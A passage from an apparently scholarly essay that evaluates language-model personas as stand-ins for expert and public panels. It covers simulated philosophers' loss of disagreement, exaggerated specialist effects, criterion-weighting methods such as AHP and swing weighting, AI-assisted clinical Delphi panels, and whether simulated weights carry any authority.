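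The direction of the distortion changes with the topic, so an organiser can't correct for it by shrinking every group difference by the same amount. Switching models doesn't reliably help either, since Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group differently on the same question. An agency that wants to know how a policy would affect a particular group should ask people from that group.

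### What carries over to experts

Experts may be easier to simulate than ordinary survey respondents in one respect, because they write more public text. A model may have been trained on an economist's articles about the question an organiser wants to ask. Most of the survey personas lacked this kind of question-specific information. However, many useful panellists, such as engineers who inspect dikes, have published little or nothing.

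Experts are in some ways harder to simulate than the public. A voter's party gives a language model a strong clue about many political attitudes, but two hydrologists with the same degree, job and income may still disagree about a river because only one of them trusts a particular flood model. A short persona is unlikely to mention that trust. Pollsters have also never asked most specialist questions, so a language model can't rely on published results as it probably can for presidential approval.

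These weaknesses are harder to detect in expert panels because the panels are small. Comparisons with public surveys have shown that simulations can get the relationships between answers wrong, but a panel of 12 would rarely provide enough data to test for this. The exact error rates from public surveys shouldn't be applied to experts, because those rates come from different people answering different questions.

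An organiser who has answers from real experts can test whether a simulation captures anything about them as individuals. The organiser subtracts the human average for each question from both the real and the simulated answers, then calculates the correlation between what remains. Next, the organiser randomly reassigns the simulated experts to different real ones, keeping each simulated expert's answers together, and repeats the calculation 1,000 times. If the correct pairing doesn't produce a higher correlation than at least 95% of the random ones, there is no good evidence that the personas capture the individual experts' views. With only a handful of experts or questions, the test could easily miss a modest ability to tell the experts apart, but it would at least stop the organiser from mistaking a good estimate of the average for knowledge of individual experts' views.

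## Simulating moral and philosophical positions

Philosophers are a hard test for simulated panels because they disagree about so much. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked 100 questions on subjects such as free will, the existence of God and capital punishment, and 1,785 philosophers completed it. Philosophers can also list their positions on public profiles. Shi and Haupt's study of simulated philosophers, mentioned earlier, used 277 of these profiles to test whether language models reproduce the disagreement.

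### Building 277 simulated philosophers

Each persona stated where one real philosopher works, where and when they earned their doctorate, and up to five specialisms and up to eight other interests. It included none of their views. Shi and Haupt ran the personas on six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained further. They set the temperature to 0, so each persona gave its most likely answer instead of a random draw.

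They coded every answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), with 0.5 for agnostic, and calculated the variance of the answers to each question. The disagreement ratios below are the square roots of the variance ratios. The last column shows how well each model reproduced which opinions go together, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the answers | Average variance | Disagreement ratio | Match with human correlations |
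| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real philosophers | 0.0623 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0433 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0416 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0289 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.0280 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.0277 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0267 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0261 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

(The variances quoted earlier come from the project's web page, which codes the answers differently and shows a wider gap.)

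Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most varied model, gave all its personas the same answer on 10 of the 100 questions. The size of the gap between the models and the real philosophers is uncertain, though, because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions. People may prefer to answer questions on which they have firm views, which would increase the human spread. The models' data had gaps too, covering between 30% and 64% of the answers. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both a philosopher and their simulated counterpart had answered.

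Some narrowing would happen even with a perfect model. A biography says little about whether someone believes in free will, so the best guess is nearly the same for many different people. If Y is an answer and X is the biography, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)].

Some of the variation in people's answers can be predicted from their biographies, and the rest is disagreement among people with the same biography. A panel simulated by guessing the average answer for each biography leaves out that disagreement. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found that standard machine-learning models also gave too narrow a range of answers when they predicted responses to a Taiwanese election survey, so the problem is not limited to language models.

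Raising the temperature would probably not have restored much of the missing disagreement, though random draws could in principle do so. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model gave the same answer in over 94% of calls, even though it could describe the distribution it was supposed to draw from.

### Specialists who all think alike

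The simulated philosophers kept 42% to 70% of the human variance, which is probably more than their biographies could justify. Some of this spread came from exaggerated links between a philosopher's field and their opinions, which Shi and Haupt call specialist effects. The models answered as if people in the same field held very similar views.

In the full 2020 survey, the strongest correlation between any background fact and any position was 0.29, so no single fact explained more than about 8% of the variation in a position. With GPT-5.1, the correlation between specialising in philosophy of biology and holding the "biological view" of personal identity was 0.93, which would explain 86% of the variation. On this view, a person is a living organism and survives as long as the organism does. Philosophers of biology are not known to favour it, and the model may have linked the two only because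 their names are similar.

Shi and Haupt checked such effects against both their own sample and the full survey. The figures show how much more often specialists held a position than other philosophers did, in percentage points:

| Specialism and position | Full survey | The 277 philosophers | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ancient philosophy and an Aristotelian view of practical reason | +26 | +1.9 | +68.9 |
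| Philosophy of biology and the biological view of personal identity | No significant difference | +11.4 | +43 in four models |

The full survey is more reliable here because the sample had fewer than five specialists in each of these fields. It shows that one stereotype was partly true but greatly exaggerated, and that the other had little or no basis.

Shi and Haupt count one strong link as accurate, the one between specialising in philosophy of religion and believing in God. In the full survey, 77.8% of these specialists believed in God, compared with about 17% of other philosophers. GPT-5.1 got the direction right, but its correlation was 0.88, three times the highest correlation in the survey. Its personas therefore left out most of the disagreement within each group, including that of religious philosophers who work on other subjects and atheists who specialise in religion.

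One version of the paper's abstract says that specialist effects partly drive the loss of disagreement, while a version from April 2026 says only that they are associated with it. The weaker wording is better, because the missing disagreement is between people in the same field. Exaggerating the differences between fields increases a panel's overall spread, so it can't explain why that spread is too small.

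Shi and Haupt compared specialist effects with the full survey's published results, but they could not recalculate the spread because they did not have each respondent's answers. The comparison is also limited because 74% of their own sample was North American, compared with 50% of the full survey.

### Results by field

The models' errors varied widely between fields. These are typical errors on the scale from 0 to 1:

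| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy of science | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Metaphysics | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Applied ethics | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Logic | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Philosophy of religion | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Answering "agnostic" to every question could never produce an error above 0.5, so Llama did worse on applied ethics and religion than it would have by answering "agnostic" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on both but did poorly on logic. An organiser who tested a model on one field would learn little about how it does in another.

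Across all the models, the error was smallest on whether other beings have minds (0.11) and largest on whether one would choose immortality (0.49). The questions on politics and capital punishment were also among the five with the largest errors. Shi and Haupt conclude that models do well where the profession agrees and badly where personal conviction matters. The measure itself partly produces this pattern, since an answer that nearly everybody gives is easy to predict. But an organiser who wants value judgements will mostly be asking questions on which people disagree, and those answers are harder to predict.

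### Which philosophical views go together

Philosophers' opinions are related across subjects. For example, those in the sample who thought the mind is purely physical also tended to be atheists (a correlation of about 0.52). Shi and Haupt calculated the correlation between every pair of questions for the real philosophers and for each model, then compared the two sets. The best match was only 0.16.

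That figure is weaker evidence against the simulation than it seems. If the philosophers had each chosen their questions independently, only about ten of them would have answered any given pair of questions. A correlation based on ten people is mostly noise, so even a perfect simulation would have scored far below 1. The comparison lacks a second sample of real philosophers as a benchmark, like the human sample that Kumagae and Kaneko used when they tested simulated members of the public.

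Shi and Haupt also looked for principal components, patterns of answers that tend to rise and fall together. The six largest explained 28% to 34% of the variation in the models' answers but only 22% in the philosophers'. They take this to suggest that disagreement among the models varies along fewer dimensions. In the full survey, however, the six largest explained at least 29%, which is within the models' range, so the sparse data or a difference in method could account for the gap. The evidence that the models show too little disagreement is stronger than the evidence that they organise it wrongly, although the exaggerated specialist effects support both claims.

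### What fine-tuning changed

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They built 3,434 pairs from the positions of 226 philosophers, using the real position as the preferred answer and its opposite as the rejected one.

After fine-tuning, the general pattern of correlations moved closer to the human one, with a standard measure of the difference falling by 60%. But the match on particular pairs of questions rose only from 0.06 to 0.08, and the variance fell by a third. The fine-tuned model gave every persona the same answer on 15 questions.

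Fine-tuning also halved the errors in applied ethics and philosophy of religion, but the model started to answer "agnostic" much more often. It may have become more accurate largely by taking fewer positions, which is not what an organiser wants from a panel on contested questions. It is therefore worth checking the spread of a fine-tuned model's answers as well as its error.

### A more favourable result from the philosophy of science

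In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used an existing survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see. The main alternative is instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for making predictions. Participants rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100.

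GPT-3.5-turbo then answered as each of the 535 people. The physicists' personas included their field, years of research, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental and basic or applied, while the philosophers' personas included their preferred position in the debate. The model came out before the survey's results did, so it could not have memorised them.

On a typical statement, the average simulated answer was 8.4 points from the real average for physicists and 8.9 points for philosophers. The gap was under 10 points on 21 of the 30 statements for physicists and on 19 for philosophers. The largest gap, 24.6 points, was on whether general relativity is just a useful tool.

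This is a decent match, but it doesn't measure how much the simulated physicists differed from each other. The standard deviation of the real answers was larger than that of the simulated ones, on average by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 points for philosophers. For comparison, answers spread evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of about 29 points. The simulated answers also formed a bell curve, while the real ones were either spread out or piled up near one end.

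Pizzochero and Dellaferrera argue that a human judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart, because their ranges overlap on every statement. But ranges overlap easily when human answers vary widely, and a judge who saw the full distributions could probably tell the populations apart.

The simulated answers were also more coherent, meaning that a persona that agreed with one realist statement tended to agree with the others and reject the instrumentalist ones. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera provocatively suggest that this might make machines the better philosophers. But their measure penalises some respectable positions. An entity realist, for example, believes that electrons exist but doubts that the theories about them describe reality. Such a person could reasonably agree with a realist statement about electrons and an instrumentalist one about general relativity, but doing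 so would lower their coherence score.

The two studies differ in measure, topic, persona data and model, but the difference in measure explains most of their apparent conflict. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera emphasise averages, while Shi and Haupt emphasise spread and correlations. The findings agree where the measures overlap. Both studies found too little disagreement in the models' answers, and Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the match between individuals can be limited.

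The topic may have helped too, since philosophy of science was the field where Shi and Haupt found the smallest average error. Telling the model the philosophers' positions seems to have mattered less than one might expect, because the averages for physicists were just as accurate without them. The choice of model mattered very little. GPT-3.5-turbo's average gap for physicists was 8.4 points, compared with 8.6 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano.

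### Right averages, missing views

A simulation can get every average right and still leave out some of the positions people hold. Suppose four philosophers advise a hospital on who should get a scarce kidney. They consider whether younger patients should come first and whether patients who caused their own illness should have lower priority.

| Philosopher | Younger first (real) | Lower priority (real) | Younger first (simulated) | Lower priority (simulated) |
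| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dina | No | No | No | No |
| Support | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The simulation reproduces the support for each rule exactly. Its disagreement ratio is 1 on both questions, and six of its eight individual answers are correct. But no simulated philosopher holds Bruno's or Chen's position. The correlation between the two answers is 0 among the real philosophers and 1 among the simulated ones.

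The hospital would see two opposing camps and conclude that half the panel supports adopting both rules, when only Amara does. It would also miss the reasons for accepting one rule without the other, which it may need to find a compromise.

### Agreement with lay people and the quality of advice

Most comparisons of models' moral judgements with people's have not measured the range of views. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) compared averages in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They gave models the same stories about kidney transplants that lay participants had read in a 2024 study. In each story, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran each set-up ten times per condition.

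People and models gave almost the same average rating, 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale, when asked whether the patient was responsible for the harmful behaviour. But when asked who should get the kidney, most people chose the patient without the harmful habit, while the models mostly chose to decide at random. Extended reasoning brought the models closer to people on responsibility but, if anything, moved them further away on who should get the kidney.

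The models therefore agreed almost perfectly with people on one moral question but not on the next question about the same patients. An organiser who validated a simulated panel on judgements of responsibility, then used it to predict the allocation decision, would have been badly wrong. The models' answer was a poor prediction of what these people wanted, but that does not show it was morally worse. Random allocation treats the patients equally, and a panel of medical ethicists might prefer it.

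Hosseini and colleagues cite other studies, from 2023 to 2025, in which people rated models' moral advice on real dilemmas above that of professional ethicists. These ratings are relevant to someone who wants help thinking through a decision, but they can't show how many ethicists would agree with the advice. A model could write the best-rated advice on every dilemma and still give the same recommendation each time, even where people disagree for good reasons.

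The range of views a model expresses depends partly on what the prompt asks it to do. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas where no more than 70% of respondents chose the same answer. They tested five models in three roles: answering the question, judging between two opposing answers, and debating another copy of the model while a third copy judged.

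The models often called the question debatable when they answered directly and the prompt offered a neutral option, but they were much more likely to pick a side when they judged two opposing answers. The more consistently a judge picked one side, the less its verdicts resembled the split among people. Debates didn't solve the problem, because the judge tended to keep its original position whichever models were debating.

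Yet the models could write good arguments for either side, and judges that scored each argument separately often gave both high marks. A model that nearly always votes the same way may still be able to explain why others would disagree.

### What artificial consensus rules out

Shi and Haupt conclude that current models may be unsuitable for eliciting values when philosophical diversity needs to be represented accurately. This is right for mapping disagreement, because an organiser who wants to know how many experts hold a view, how strongly a panel is split or which positions go together needs the simulation to reproduce those patterns correctly. If the simulation has removed much of the disagreement, enlarging the panel or averaging more carefully won't restore it.

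The models' consensus misrepresents what philosophers think, even if it is correct. Nobody can test the possible defense that the models agree because they reason better than people do and so come closer to the moral truth. Their agreement would look the same if they all shared a bias.

Asking one model to simulate the whole panel in a single prompt, or to estimate the percentage of philosophers who hold each view, might produce more varied results. But the security study by Giarimpampa and colleagues found that such percentages can be very stable and still wrong, so researchers would need to check them against real answers too.

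Listing considerations or objections is different, because each one has to appear only once. Suppose every persona has an independent 5% chance of raising a certain objection. The chance that at least one of 50 personas raises it is

1 − 0.95^50,

or about 92%. A panel can therefore badly misrepresent how common an objection is and still put it on the list. The organiser can also ask directly for the strongest arguments against a proposal, without pretending that they come from 50 different people.

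The weakness of this argument is that it assumes independence. If the base model never produces a particular objection, adding personas will not produce it. Adding other models may not supply the missing objections either, since the five that Kim, Chang and colleagues tested still missed about a quarter of the human writers' arguments. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found that newer models gave more diverse information than older ones but less diverse information than a web search, and that giving models retrieved documents increased diversity.

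The structure of the panel can also affect the list. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared panels that generated ideas using three different models with panels that used only one. Using three models increased diversity by 34% and 15% in two set-ups where some panellists had more authority than others, but did not improve it when all panellists had equal authority. Panels of equals were already more diverse, so removing the hierarchy is a sensible first step.

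An organiser can test a panel's coverage of objections on a moral question that people have already debated at length. Someone who has not seen the panel's answers lists the objections people raised, and the organiser counts how many the panel found. The organiser should count common and rare objections separately, because a panel that finds 90% of the common ones may still miss most of the rare ones. The final list should leave out how many personas made each point, or readers will mistake those numbers for votes.

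## Criterion weights, clinical recommendations and the authority to decide

Even with a complete list of objections to a proposal, somebody has to decide how much each one should count. When a decision involves several criteria, such as safety, cost and delay, this means giving each criterion a weight, and the weights often determine which option is chosen. Researchers have started to take these weights from language models, usually without comparing them with a human panel's.

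### How panels turn values into numbers

Swing weighting derives weights from questions about specific improvements. Suppose a clinic is comparing appointment schedules. Depending on the schedule, patients wait between 10 and 60 minutes, staff work up to two hours of overtime, and running costs range from £10,000 to £20,000 a week. The facilitator asks each panellist to imagine a schedule that is worst on all three criteria and to choose the criterion they would most like to move from worst to best. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the panellist scores the other two relative to it. Scores of 100 for waiting, 60 for overtime and 40 for cost give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

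The weights depend on the ranges. If the longest wait were only 15 minutes, reducing it to 10 would be a small gain, so waiting should get a much lower weight, even if the panellist cares about patients' time as much as before. A general question about how important waiting is leaves out the range, so we can't tell from the answer how much overtime a shorter wait is worth.

The analytic hierarchy process compares criteria in pairs. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) sets out the steps. For each pair, the panellist says how many times more important one criterion is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). The organiser puts the answers in a table, divides each entry by its column total and averages each row to get the weights.

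| | Waiting | Overtime | Cost | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Overtime | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Cost | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

This panellist is slightly inconsistent. If waiting is three times as important as overtime, and overtime twice as important as cost, waiting should be six times as important as cost, not five. The consistency ratio measures such conflicts:

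CR = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × RI).

Here n is the number of criteria, and λ is a figure calculated from the table that equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent. RI is a benchmark for random answers, 0.58 for three criteria. In this example λ is 3.004 and the ratio is about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1. Someone who said waiting is three times as important as overtime, overtime three times as important as cost, and cost three times as important as waiting would have a ratio of 1.15.

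Health economists usually value health states by asking people to give something up. In a time trade-off, a person who considers ten years in a health state as good as seven years in full health values that state at 0.7. In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between two described options, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature contributed to the choices. If an extra year of life raises an option's score by 0.4 and an extra $10,000 in cost lowers it by 0.2, a year is worth $20,000 to the people who answered.

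### Weights from simulated hospital staff

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested whether the criterion weights that models produce are stable enough to use in running a hospital. They did not compare these weights with those of any human panel, and they state that the weights may not represent what real patients or staff want.

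They began with an outpatient clinic. Three personas on the small model Qwen3.5-4B represented patient intake, the doctor and the scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9. The initial ratings looked sensible. When the clinic's description included longer waits, all three personas rated waiting time 0.5 to 0.7 points higher. Each persona also gave more relative weight to the criterion linked to its role than the other two personas did.

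The personas then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's ratings, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. For comparison, Boresta and colleagues used a formula that simply moved every rating 35% of the way to the average in each round. They checked the role differences for three personas in four situations, making 12 checks in all:

| Procedure | Role difference kept | No clear difference | Role difference reversed |
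| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanging ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchanging ratings and reasons | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The discussions often destroyed the order of the ratings, which the formula was bound to keep, even though every prompt repeated the persona's role. They also weakened the personas' response to the clinic's situation. The personas initially rated waiting time 0.59 points more important when waits were long, but this difference fell to 0.29 after they exchanged ratings, and to 0.19 when they also gave reasons. In the later rounds, 96% of the valid replies cited another persona's argument, but only 9% of those about the clinic with long waits cited its waiting time.

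Discussion did not always bring the personas closer to agreement either. When the clinic was running late, their weights ended up about twice as far apart as at the start. These differences no longer reliably matched the personas' roles, so an organiser could be wrong to read them as a real conflict between doctors and schedulers.

Boresta and colleagues also inferred weights from choices, as in a discrete choice experiment. Personas of a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between ways of running an emergency department. Each option specified the average waiting time and how many hours a week a minor injuries unit would open, and every pair appeared in both orders.

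The choices depended heavily on the order of the options. Qwen3.5-9B's personas chose the first option in 86% to 90% of cases, and those of the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 69% to 82%. A persona with no order bias would choose it in about half. When one option was better on both counts, the larger model always chose it. But when the options involved a trade-off, its patient persona made the same choice in both orders only 35% of the time.

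Showing every pair in both orders reveals this bias but can't always correct it. If a persona always chooses the first option, averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split on every pair, which contains no information about its preferences. Waiting times and opening hours clearly helped predict new choices for only two of the six combinations of model and persona.

Small errors in these weights can change the decision. For the larger model's operations persona, two reasonable estimates of the weight on waiting were 0.645 and 0.662. The best option changes at 0.658, so the choice of estimate determined whether the unit should open for 48 or 56 hours a week.

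Boresta and colleagues dealt with this by looking for options that do reasonably well across a range of weights. This changed the decision in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and 5 of 6 for the emergency department. The approach protects against uncertainty within that range, but real patients might still reject the result if their weights lie outside it. The study used only small and medium-sized models, and larger ones might give steadier answers.

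### Other comparisons, with and without people

Han and colleagues compared models with humans, but not on the weights. Pairs of law students used the analytic hierarchy process to answer legal questions, such as how distinctive a trademark is. The task was hard for people too, and 12 of their 20 sets of annotations failed the quality checks. Models then answered the same questions. GPT-4o mini agreed with the students' final decisions 80% of the time when a single prompt explained the whole process. But when another model judged which of three prompts produced criteria closest to the students', it chose this one in only 13 of 75 cases, fewer than either alternative. The model could therefore reach the students' conclusions without weighing the same things. These questions also have accepted legal answers, so they test little about values.

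Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025), in *One for All*, report accuracy of around 60% for ordinary models on three rating tasks and around 95% after fine-tuning. They call the fine-tuned result human expert level, but no human panel set weights alongside the models. For one task, rating suppliers, the correct answers came from a formula with weights of 56.50% for profit margin, 26.22% for delivery, 11.75% for shipping mode and 5.53% for market. The same four percentages are also the weights of the four shipping modes, which suggests a stock pattern of comparisons more than a considered judgement about suppliers. A model can therefore score well on this task by learning the formula, whether or not anyone would endorse its weights.

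The most favourable evidence comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, by Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues. In the study, GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model and the people put similar values on several of these features. The model's choices also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choices did.

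That last result is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two lives. A model that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model can therefore predict a person's choice better than another person can because it never gives the minority's answer. Such a model can help an agency estimate a typical valuation, but not how many people disagree.

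*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tests GPT-4 on a task closer to a clinical decision, predicting choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. The 50 patients were synthetic, reconstructed statistically from real patients' answers, so even perfect predictions would not directly show agreement with real patients.

### Why consistency and agreement are weak evidence

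A low consistency ratio shows that a set of comparisons fits together, not that the weights are right or reflect anyone's actual priorities. If the panellist in the example above had reversed every answer, for instance by rating cost five times as important as waiting, the ratio would still be about 0.003.

An organiser can also force the answers to be consistent. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several personas' comparisons and then adjusts them mathematically until they pass a consistency check. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, every table passed, while none did under a rival method that relied on debate between personas. The adjustment may remove careless errors, and in one test on hotels it slightly improved the final ranking. But a weak model's perfect pass rate comes from the adjustment and is not evidence of good judgement. Wu and colleagues tested the method on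 films, hotels and beers, without a human panel to compare the weights against.

Organisers can force agreement in the same way. Boresta and colleagues describe an earlier procedure that discards outlying weights and moves the rest towards the average until a standard measure of agreement stabilises. This would produce consensus from almost any starting point, even when the panel's members deeply and reasonably disagree.

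### Two camps and an option nobody prefers

The following example shows what this can hide. Half of a panel cares mostly about the first of three criteria, and the other half mostly about the third. Each option has a score from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and its total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by that criterion's weight.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Option A | Option B | Option C |
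| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of option A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | | |
| Scores of option B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | | | |
| Scores of option C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | | | |
| Weights and totals, first camp | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.80** | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Weights and totals, second camp | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 | **0.80** | 0.58 |
| Average weights and totals | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.58** |

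The first camp prefers A and the second prefers B, each with a score of 0.80. C scores highest under the average weights, at 0.58, although neither camp ranks it first.

If a simulated panel clustered near the average, all its panellists would prefer C, even though their weights could vary somewhat. With the second weight fixed at 0.2, C wins for anyone whose first weight is between 0.32 and 0.48.

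C may well be the right choice, because both camps rank it second and it spares each the option it likes least. But a decision-maker should present it as a compromise that both camps have reason to be unhappy with, and may want to look for a better one. The choice also depends on the relative size of the camps, which a panel that leaves them out can't show. If the first camp had two-thirds of the members, the average weights would be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and A would beat C by 0.60 to 0.58.

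### Models in clinical consensus panels

Clinical recommendations combine evidence with judgements about acceptable risk, cost and inconvenience. Two studies added a model to the panels that write these recommendations and kept people in charge of the result.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise evidence and answer the questionnaire alongside human experts. Both did the work at Google, which makes Gemini and funded the study. They first asked Gemini to reproduce 40 conclusions from six published consensus documents on subjects such as concussion and back pain. It fully matched 38 of them and partly matched the other two. (The paper's discussion gives a different figure, 84% of 32 items.)

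The instructions limited Gemini to sources published before each document. But the documents came out between 2012 and 2024, so they may have been in its training data, and an instruction can't remove what a model has already learned. So the 95% match is weak evidence that Gemini could have reached the conclusions independently.

Speed and Metwally then gave 20 statements about chronic insomnia to six sleep specialists and to Gemini. Gemini's answer fell in the same broad category (agree, neutral or disagree) as the majority's on 19 of them. The exception concerned a newer class of sleeping drug, which Gemini endorsed without reservation, while the specialists gave mixed ratings and mentioned limited long-term data and restrictions on prescribing. The statements came from an earlier consensus study, so someone who agreed with most of them might also have scored well.

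The specialists and Gemini differed more in their reasons than in their ratings. The specialists drew on their experience with patients, what is practical, and how treatment should change over time, none of which appeared in Gemini's reasons. Such reasons often explain why a recommendation that looks good in trials is wrong for a particular patient.

In two further panels, six senior experts rated 143 items on endurance running and 159 on strength training. Gemini differed from the experts on four of the strength-training items, including whether novices should lift until they can't complete another repetition. Its answers had support in the literature but lacked the experts' caution about safety.

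People still did most of the work that gives a consensus its authority. A human facilitator wrote the questionnaires with Gemini's help, approved its sources, classified everyone's reasons and judged whether Gemini agreed with the experts. The facilitator also decided whether differing ratings had compatible reasons behind them and so counted as "conditional consensus". That category covered 94 of the 159 strength-training items, so one person's interpretation largely determined how united the panel appeared. Replacing the facilitator with a model would give it much more influence than adding it as a seventh panellist.

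*A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, 2026) used AI for a narrower task, revising statements that had not reached consensus. The study randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% agreed with it. People revised the failed statements for one panel. For the other, a set of AI tools read the comments, searched a fixed library of documents and drafted revisions with citations.

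| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed in the first round | 20 of 28 (71%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Failed statements that passed after revision | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Passed by the end | 26 of 28 (93%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The paper concludes that the AI tools rescued a greater proportion of failed statements, but the two panels' rates were almost equal. The AI-assisted panel improved more because it started with more failed statements. In the first round, before AI was used on the statements, two randomly assigned human panels passed 20 and 13 of the same 28 statements. A simulated panel that differed from one of them by seven statements would therefore not necessarily be worse than a second human panel.

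Two human reviewers checked the references and summaries and approved every AI revision, with only four small changes to the wording. The panellists then voted on the revised statements, so the people responsible for the consensus could still reject any of them. Nello did not measure whether the tools saved time.

A higher pass rate also isn't always an improvement, because the easiest way to get 75% of a panel to accept a disputed statement may be to make it vaguer. Someone who hasn't seen the votes could check for this by judging whether each revised statement would still lead to the same clinical action.

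### Who may set the weights

Even a perfect prediction of a panel's weights would leave open whether anyone has to accept them. The argument that they don't runs as follows:

1. A weight in a public decision favours some people's interests over others', for example patients' time over staff's evenings.
2. No measurement can show the losers that the weight is correct, so they need another reason to accept it.
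3. That reason is that they had a say, or that somebody who represents them and answers to them did.
4. A simulated panel gives them no say, and nobody chose it to represent them or can remove it.
5. Its weights therefore don't bind them, however accurate they are.

People who vote against a tax still have to pay it because they could vote, so even a correct forecast of how they would have voted doesn't oblige them to pay. People may also change their minds when they have to take responsibility for an answer, and a forecast of their present opinion gives them no chance to do that.

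The argument applies less to private decisions. A company that spends its own money on its own product can take its weights from wherever it likes, as long as it doesn't put other people at risk.

A public body could also adopt a model's weights as its own, just as a minister may take a consultant's advice. The authority would then come from the minister, who would have to understand the weights, defend them and answer for the results. This shortcut seems wrong to me only if the minister uses the simulation to avoid that responsibility, by claiming that patients or the public have already agreed.

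### The harm of being misrepresented

If a simulation gets a group's values wrong, the group may receive a decision its members would have opposed, and none of them was present to correct the mistake. The risk is greater for people with low incomes, less education or no job, because simulated survey answers have been less accurate for them. The error can also outlast the decision, because once an agency has announced that disabled people support a policy, a disabled person who objects looks like an exception.

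In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, describes another danger. Politicians help shape what the public thinks about. If they learn about public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, an artificial opinion could become part of the real debate.

Claudio Novelli, whom Karpas also interviewed, helped write rules for when political parties may use simulated focus groups. Under these rules, parties should not use them to find out how voters understand politics. Whether a party may use them to test a message or position depends on how serious and reversible the decision is and on how the simulation represents people. Internal brainstorming is low-risk, unlike deciding whether to enter an alliance.

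Simulating a particular person raises a separate question of consent. Someone who agreed to an interview about their health has not necessarily agreed to let a model answer new questions in their name, and a more accurate simulation is more intrusive. Asking permission and letting people see and withdraw the answers would address much of the problem, but would take some of the time that simulation saves.

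### Experts are unrepresentative too

A defender of simulated panels could argue that human panels have little claim to represent anyone either. Ten health experts set the 1996 disability weights for the whole world. Speed and Metwally chose experts for their depth of experience rather than to represent a population, although they accept that other subjects may need wider involvement.

Small panels also miss views by chance. If 5% of people hold a certain view, a random panel of ten has about a 60% chance of including none of them (0.95^10). A simulation could produce that view in minutes, and the panel may reach a fairer decision if it takes the view seriously.

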